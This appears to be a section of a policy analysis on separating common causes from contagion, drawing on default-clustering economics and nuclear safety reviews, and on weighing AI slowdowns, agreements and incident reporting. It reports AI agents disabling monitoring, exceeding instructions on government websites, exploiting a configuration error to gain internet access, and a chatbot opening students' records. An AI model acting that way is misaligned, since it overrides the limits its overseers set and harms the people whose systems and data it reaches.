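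Companies tend to default in clusters. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) describes three possible reasons. A weak economy may hurt many companies at once, which is a common cause. One default may directly damage other companies, as the collapse of the Penn Central railroad did in 1970. Economists call this contagion. Finally, a default may reveal a problem that other companies could share, as Enron's did by exposing accounting irregularities.

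Das and colleagues studied 2,770 American companies and 495 defaults between 1979 and 2004. They estimated each company's risk of default every month from its finances, its share price, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided time into units that each contained one expected default, so the units were shorter when the total risk was high. If the measured risks accounted for all the clustering, defaults would be scattered randomly on this time scale. In periods with eight expected defaults, for example, the actual number would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of eight.

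The defaults were more clustered than that. Das and colleagues concluded that the measured risks explained much of the correlation but not all of it. The rest could have come from contagion or an unmeasured common cause. They suspected growth in industrial production was one such cause, but the extra clustering remained after they included it.

In *Correlation in corporate defaults*, Lando and Nielsen (2010) used almost the same list of defaults with a different formula for risk, and the extra clustering was no longer statistically significant. They also noticed that the test misses any contagion that spreads through the variables it holds fixed. If one company's collapse lowers another's share price, the second company's measured risk goes up, so the test doesn't count its default as contagion. They looked for this kind of contagion separately and found no evidence of it.

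Later work has not settled the matter. *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence* modifies the 2007 test and, as its title suggests, supports common causes. Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, favor hidden common causes and calculate that banks ignoring them could underestimate extreme losses by a factor of ten. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, allow for both observed and hidden common causes and still find strong evidence of contagion.

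Coarse data make it harder to tell contagion from a common cause. Mori (2026) had only yearly totals of company defaults from 1920 to 2023 (*Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*), and contagion and a changing economy can produce very similar totals. Changes in the economic environment explained most of the variation, but adding a form of contagion that grows with each default clearly improved the fit for riskier companies. The evidence for contagion was weak for safer companies, which rarely default. Mori expects more frequent data to help, because a bad economy lasts longer than the shock from a single default.

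An analyst of AI could make both of the mistakes that economists worry about, one of which is missing a common cause. If incompetent management causes both misaligned models and poor oversight, the two failures will still occur together among companies with the same schedule, and misalignment will seem to damage oversight when it doesn't.

The other mistake is to hold fixed a factor through which the cause has its effect. Suppose 60% of agencies that receive many AI-written submissions have a backlog, compared with 20% of other agencies. Agencies overlook serious problems 50% of the time if they have a backlog and 10% of the time if they don't. The agencies with many AI-written submissions then overlook serious problems 34% of the time, and the others 18%. An analyst who compared only agencies with equal backlogs would find no difference and might conclude that AI was harmless.

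If AI systems speed up AI research, greater capability may harm institutions partly by raising the pace, and an analyst who holds the pace fixed will miss that part of the harm. Finding a remaining link is therefore more convincing than finding none, provided the analyst has measured the other common causes well.

### Comparing institutions

Courts, journals and agencies in the same country face the same pace of AI development and the same international race, but some are much more exposed to AI than others. If the share of decisions with serious errors rose from 4% to 9% in courts that receive many AI-written filings, and from 3% to 5% in other courts, the extra rise of 3 percentage points would be an estimate of AI's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which analysts can partly check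 by seeing whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

Institutions often influence how exposed they are, which can bias the comparison. The curl project attracted AI-written reports partly because it paid for reports. Hospitals with too few staff may be the first to adopt AI, and their care might have declined without it. A large agency could avoid this problem by giving an AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its offices this year and to the rest next year. But the comparison would still miss any harm that affected every office equally, such as a general loss of public trust.

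The order of events also provides evidence. AI can't have started a decline that began before anyone used it, but it may have made the decline faster. If trust in courts fell by one point a year until 2022 and by three points a year afterward, AI could be responsible for up to two of the three points, assuming that the old trend would have continued. An early decline is evidence against an effect of existing AI capabilities, but people may still have caused it by responding to AI they expected, as the investors who pay for lobbying do.

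### Level or rate?

Steady progress makes it almost impossible to tell a level effect from a rate effect. If capability C grows by a constant percentage g each year, then

dC/dt = g × C.

While the growth rate g is constant, the speed of progress is proportional to the level, so harm caused by one will also track the other perfectly. More years of data won't help show which one causes the harm unless g changes.

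A long pause would be the clearest test, because only a rate effect should fade during it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, which is far too short, and other companies' models were still available.

Late adopters may be more informative. Suppose one court system has used AI since 2023, while another bans it until 2027 and then adopts the latest tools all at once. Both would then have the same level of AI, but the second would have had no time to adjust. If the second does worse at first and catches up within a few years, the harm is mostly a rate effect. If both do equally badly and neither improves, it is mostly a level effect. However, the late adopter can copy the early one's solutions, which would make the rate effect look smaller than it was for the early adopter.

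To detect the effect of racing, researchers could record how long each company tests its models and check whether that time gets shorter when a rival releases a similar model. A sudden cut in testing just after a rival's release, with no change in the company's own model, would be good evidence of a race effect.

### Reconstructing a failure

Engineers often have too few accidents to analyze statistically, so they also study how each one happened. They distinguish a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts, from a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part causes another to fail. A fire that destroys the cables of two pumps is a common cause. In a cascade, one pump breaks and the other fails under the extra load. Quickly repairing the first pump would save the second only in the cascade.

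Nuclear engineers learned the importance of this distinction from the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The study estimated the probability of a reactor accident by breaking the accident down into smaller failures. In *WASH-1400*, Bartel (2016) traces the idea to a 1953 memo by a statistician at General Electric, who proposed studying each event in a "chain of events" and then combining the results. The company gave up on realistic estimates within months, partly because its staff couldn't imagine all the ways a reactor might fail.

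In 1977 the NRC set up an outside group to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticized an "inadequate treatment of common cause failure". The study had considered common causes only in accident sequences already selected for other reasons. Other sequences, which looked too unlikely to matter, might have become likely if one event could trigger several of their steps.

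Common causes also leave engineers fewer chances to learn from individual failures. If three safeguards each fail independently once in a hundred trials, all three fail together once in a million. Over 10,000 trials, engineers would see each safeguard fail about a hundred times, while the chance of an accident would be only 1%. But a common cause can disable all three the first time it occurs.

The NRC's reviewers had a recent example in the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The plant had violated rules on keeping cables apart. Seven of the reactor's eleven relief valves failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. The Reactor Safety Study treated the timing of the last failure as random and calculated a 63% probability of it happening sooner.

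Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which frequent use had emptied, so their failure was not random. They wrote that, by the study's reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

Investigators can look for mechanisms in AI incidents too. When OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring, they damaged oversight directly, which investigators can see without relying on a correlation. If a rushed launch leaves a test badly isolated and its alerts unread, the deadline is a common cause. Investigators can ask whether fixing the first problem alone would have prevented the second. To answer that, they need to know what the model did, who was on duty, what the deadlines were and in what order things went wrong.

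Leaving out common causes doesn't always make analysts underestimate the total risk, because they may leave out sources of safety too. At Browns Ferry, staff improvised and saved the reactor, and Lewis and colleagues thought the study gave too little credit to such efforts. They couldn't tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they found that it was much less certain than the study implied.

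The NRC partly rejected the study in 1979, but the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with identifying safety weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. A model can therefore help identify the sources of a risk even if it estimates the size of that risk poorly.

These methods are harder to apply to AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the methods work best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance. General-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings, and some of their failures hide that anything has gone wrong.

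### One history

AI has only one history to study, with no catastrophe in it, whereas economists have hundreds of defaults and nuclear engineers have pumps and valves that break in ordinary use. Researchers can therefore test individual arrows in a causal graph, such as the one from AI-written submissions to backlogs or the one from a rival's release to shorter testing, but they can't test the whole graph. The strength of an arrow may also change, because a much more capable system might do great damage to the institutions that oversee it, while today's systems do little.

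Evidence about one arrow can still change the odds. Suppose G1, G2 and G3 start out equally likely, and a study then finds that agencies with more exposure to AI have declined more. If the chance of that finding was 0.2 under G1, 0.8 under G2 and 0.5 under G3, the probabilities become 13%, 53% and 33%. But G2 might be right about the failures that matter most and wrong about routine work at ordinary agencies. If this doubt brings the three chances closer together, to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.5, the probabilities become 30%, 37% and 33%, close to the original third each. For now, most findings about small failures should probably shift the probabilities by an amount closer to the second example than the first.

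## Which interventions work under each explanation?

Governments and companies have to choose policies before anyone knows which causal graph is right, so it helps to know which arrows each policy acts on.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July could take over the internet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed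 with him.

Amodei made a firm commitment that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Limiting the pace of AI development, however, would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate with their governments' support, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law before working on safety, but that pacing AI did not mean stopping it.

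OpenAI had already halted some of its own work. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gave a further reason for caution. Early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI also moved resources toward safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

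OpenAI announced a second halt in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the halt to a different incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed, after tightening security and barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the restart on October 1, after 11 days, which would mean the public learned of it about three weeks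 late.

Anthropic delayed training without an incident prompting it. The company moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

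Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends that the law require such a wait, initially 60 to 90 days. By early December, both companies had slowed some of their work by days or weeks, but the longer waits were still only a proposal.

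### How much time a slowdown gains

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much the 14-day wait would delay the point at which people lose the ability to stop AI. If that point comes after six more generations of models, the delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumption, the waits that Amodei recommends would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

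These figures are probably too high, because the rule restricts only the newest model and researchers can carry on with the previous one. The evaluator METR found that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Suppose that the previous model makes research 1.5 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Waiting 14 days for the new model then delays progress by only

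14 × (1 − 1.5/2) = 3.5 days,

or 21 days over six generations. The longer waits would gain 90 to 135 days.

A few months might be very useful to an AI company but almost useless to a legislature. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a *New York Times* investigation of how governments were responding to AI. In April, two members of Congress, one from each party, drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later, the bill had stalled, and the chairman of the responsible committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027.

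The length of the slowdown matters even in G1, where a slower pace cut the probability of both failures to 0.04. If the slowdown is long enough for researchers but too short for legislators, the probability of alignment failure falls to 0.2, but the probability of institutional failure stays at 0.5. The probability of both is then 0.10.

Slowing down only postpones a level effect unless institutions use the extra time for something lasting, such as hiring staff or changing how courts accept filings. Similarly, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have had little to study.

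A slowdown can also backfire if chips and algorithms keep improving while companies wait. Suppose AI normally advances by one unit a month, and companies pause for a year, then take six months to catch up to where they would have been without the pause. They would advance by three units a month while catching up, giving institutions less time to adapt to each advance.

### Agreements between rivals

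One company's slowdown does little about racing, because its rivals still have the same reasons to hurry. An agreement can change those reasons if companies expect to get caught when they break it. A company gains from cheating if

g > p × L,

where g is the value of cheating, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. If secretly skipping tests is worth $10 billion and getting caught would cost $40 billion, inspectors have to catch at least a quarter of cheats. If the company thinks a lead is worth $100 billion, no amount of inspection is enough without a larger penalty.

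Evaluators inside each company would raise p. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place in banks. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), so the penalty for breaking it is mostly damage to a company's reputation. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that auditing remains "company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the details.

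Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few American companies agree on the rules under an antitrust waiver. His objection is serious because companies that can jointly limit progress can also keep out competitors. A law that applied to every developer would answer part of it. Amodei has proposed one that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the pace of development. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from paying for harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports that last point about liability in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

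Amodei ranks possible agreements between countries by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, a limit on how fast AI improves itself harder still, and a general slowdown the hardest. The order makes sense because other governments can test a released model themselves, but they need access to a company to check how it does its research.

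Bans have the same problem. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would have a fuzzy boundary. A ban on all machine learning would have a clearer boundary but would also forbid many harmless uses.

The United States and China took a small step in September, when Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers. The White House says the two countries will set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Afterward Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

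Some proposals are meant to win the race by a safer margin rather than end it. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy chief has called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Export controls that doubled the lead could therefore double safety, but safety would not change if they also doubled the enmity.

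Amodei also hopes that companies will compete to be safe. He says Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then often take more interest in them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic, by staying near the front, also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so this approach may reduce the pressure to neglect safety while increasing the pressure to move quickly.

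### The case against slowing down

Many people who take the danger seriously still doubt that anyone can slow AI down. Anna August, an AI auditor, argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) that no company or country can risk stopping first. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary coordination "highly unrealistic". Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes a similar, earlier argument from Anthropic that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that society needs.

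OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in the autumn without any treaty, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But neither delay was long enough to show what a company would do if it were about to lose its position. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Others think a long slowdown would do harm even if it were possible. Amodei calls stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and patients would wait longer for cures. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

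About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 30 million lives, or about 0.4% of the world's population. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. People who think researchers would use the year well therefore have good reason to support a delay, while those who think it would only postpone the danger should oppose it.

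Häggström thinks Amodei's proposals are far too weak. He wants AI companies to stop and raise awareness of the danger, whether or not others follow. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads, 15% if it stops and a less careful rival takes over, and 5% if its example persuades everyone to stop. Stopping then reduces the risk only if the chance of persuading everyone is more than 50%. If the rival is just as careful, the risk stays at 10% when it takes over, so any chance of persuading everyone is enough. The case against stopping alone therefore depends heavily on a company's belief that it is safer than its competitors, and every company has a motive to believe this.

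### Protecting institutions from AI

Courts and agencies can also reduce the damage that AI does to them. According to Hendrix's summary, Hartzog and Silbey consider the design of AI systems fundamentally incompatible with civic institutions. If they are right, courts and agencies need firm limits on where they use AI. For example, a court could forbid judges to use it for sentencing, and an agency could require a named official to make and explain each decision.

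Limits on an institution's use of AI block the causal path from AI capability to institutional failure when that use does the damage. They would also leave a misaligned system with fewer decisions to corrupt. But they don't reduce the number of AI-written documents that other people send in, and they could backfire if staff used AI secretly or if cases took so long that people gave up on the courts.

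A channel reserved for verified people would help with the flood of submissions. In the earlier example of an office that can handle 10 submissions a week, cutting arrivals from 9.9 to 9 would shorten the average wait from ten weeks to one. But the office would have to verify identities without shutting out people who lack ID or need to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. A verified person can still submit AI-written text, so the channel mainly works by limiting how many submissions each person can make.

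Regulators also need people who understand the technology. Parekh notes that the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, and that the Commission appointed its 60-member scientific panel on the most advanced models only in June 2026. More experts would help a regulator notice hidden misalignment and cope with more capable systems. They would help less with a shortage of time that affects both alignment and institutions. Experts already in their jobs can save weeks when a danger appears, but they can't make a parliament vote, and a regulator that starts hiring only then may be too late. Regulators could also come to depend on experts who expect to return to the companies they oversee.

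AI tools could let officials work faster, which would help with both overload and lack of time. However, they can create a new link between the two failures. Suppose that alignment fails with probability 0.2, institutions fail with probability 0.5, and the two are independent, so the probability of both is 0.10. A government then adopts AI tools that lower the chance of institutional failure to 0.3 if the tools are aligned but raise it to 0.7 if they aren't. Institutions now fail less often overall, with probability

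0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38.

But the probability of both failures has risen to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A government that measured only its average performance would consider the tools a success. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping some staff who can do the work without AI, and by not using a developer's model to check that developer's other models.

### Alignment research

Better alignment reduces the chance of joint failure in every graph, because joint failure requires alignment to fail. It also depends less on a theory of institutions than the other interventions do. OpenAI's August plan combined alignment research with more secure research environments and closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning. Those two measures could help if the research fell short.

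Its weakness is that it may leave institutions no stronger. In G1 and G2, halving the probability of alignment failure roughly doubles the probability that AI is obedient but institutions fail, from 0.16 to 0.33. This is a good trade if a catastrophe requires both failures, and a worse one if somebody could use obedient AI to seize power.

Cappelen and colleagues also show that safety strategies can conflict. Someone who hopes that powerful AI systems will have goals compatible with ours should try to cooperate with them and create conditions in which they are content to coexist with people, while someone who relies on oversight should monitor them closely and be ready to disable them. But Cappelen and colleagues expect AI's goals to conflict with ours partly because people plan to control it. A developer can still do both, for instance by explaining the monitoring to its models and relaxing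 it as they earn trust, but nobody knows how well that would work with a system much more capable than today's.

### Preparing for the next failure

Governments can also make it more likely that a visible failure leads to action, without requiring anyone to slow down. August wants them to require developers to register their most advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and let independent auditors examine testing environments as well as released products.

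August audited a university chatbot meant to answer general questions and found that it had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it, but nobody had to record what had happened, so other organizations couldn't learn from it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Parekh notes that it largely exempts research and testing before release, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

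In the earlier version of G3 with early discovery, reporting rules that raised the share of cases that institutions discover from 25% to 75% would lower the probability that institutions fail after an alignment failure from 0.56 to 0.32. This assumes that discovery makes institutions more alert, and recent experience is mixed. OpenAI halted training after its incidents. After the July break-in, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law requiring a kill switch for AI, but he couldn't get enough support. A legal power that officials can use immediately is therefore better preparation than a well-written bill that may not pass.

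Reporting rules can also produce more reports than a regulator can read. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September, too many for a regulator with a few dozen staff. Companies may stop looking for near misses if every report can be used against them in court. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, and its regulator generally doesn't punish unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The same approach might suit minor AI incidents, with companies still fully liable for serious harm.

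Preparation also helps much less if takeoff is very fast, because the first visible failure may come too late to act on.

### Choosing without knowing the cause

The table shows where each intervention would help, with racing separated from the other reasons for a shortage of time.

| Intervention | Too little time | Racing | Capable AI overloads institutions | Misaligned AI damages institutions | How it could backfire |
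|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | Helps, if long enough | Helps if rivals slow too | Postpones the harm | Helps if researchers use the time | Sudden catch-up afterward |
| Verified agreements | Help if they slow progress | Help | Postpone the harm | Help if developers take more care | A few companies gain power |
| Limits on AI in courts and agencies | Little effect | Little effect | Help | Help | Secret use, slower decisions |
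| Technical staff for regulators | Help somewhat | Little effect | Help | Help | Dependence on industry |
| AI tools for government | Help somewhat | Little effect | Help | Do harm | A new link between the failures |
| Alignment research | Helps alignment | Helps alignment | Helps alignment | Helps both | Makes AI more useful and speeds it up |
| Incident reporting and emergency powers | Help if warnings come early | Help somewhat | Help if staff can cope | Help | Concealment, or a failed ban |

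Alignment research, technical staff and incident reporting help under several explanations. Limits on AI use in courts would not relieve a shortage of time. A slowdown in which nobody uses the extra time helps only if pace or racing is the problem.

Slowing down can still be a good choice when combined with another policy, even though it came last in the three-graph example when a government could choose only one. Slowing the pace and shielding institutions together lower the average probability of joint failure to 0.10, because each works where the other fails. A government would get the same average if it learned the correct graph first and then chose only one of these policies. Shielding combined with the alignment technique also gives 0.10. A government that can adopt two policies should therefore look for a pair that covers different explanations, rather than simply taking the two that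 score best alone.

How well each policy works can matter as much as which graph is correct. Slowing the pace lowers the probability of joint failure by 0.30 in G1 and has no effect in the other two graphs, while the alignment technique lowers it by 0.17 in all three. Slowing the pace is therefore the better choice only if the probability of G1 is above 57% (0.17 divided by 0.30). If the technique prevented a fifth of alignment failures instead of half, it would lower the probability of joint failure by only 0.068, and the threshold would fall to 23%. Alignment researchers could therefore change the ranking by finding out how well their methods work on more capable systems, even if they learned nothing about causes.

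Evidence about causes would also help in choosing between interventions. If companies cut their testing short whenever a rival releases a model, agreements between rivals deserve more of the effort. Slowing down looks better if courts that adopt AI late recover within a few years, while permanent limits look better if they never recover. Anthropic's delay until January is a small test of whether rivals match a slowdown or use it to get ahead.

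Embedded evaluators could collect much of this evidence. With an employee's access, they can record how long each test lasted, who shortened it and what a competitor had just released. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what companies chose to publish, so evaluators could be valuable even if they never slow anyone down, provided the companies let them publish their findings.
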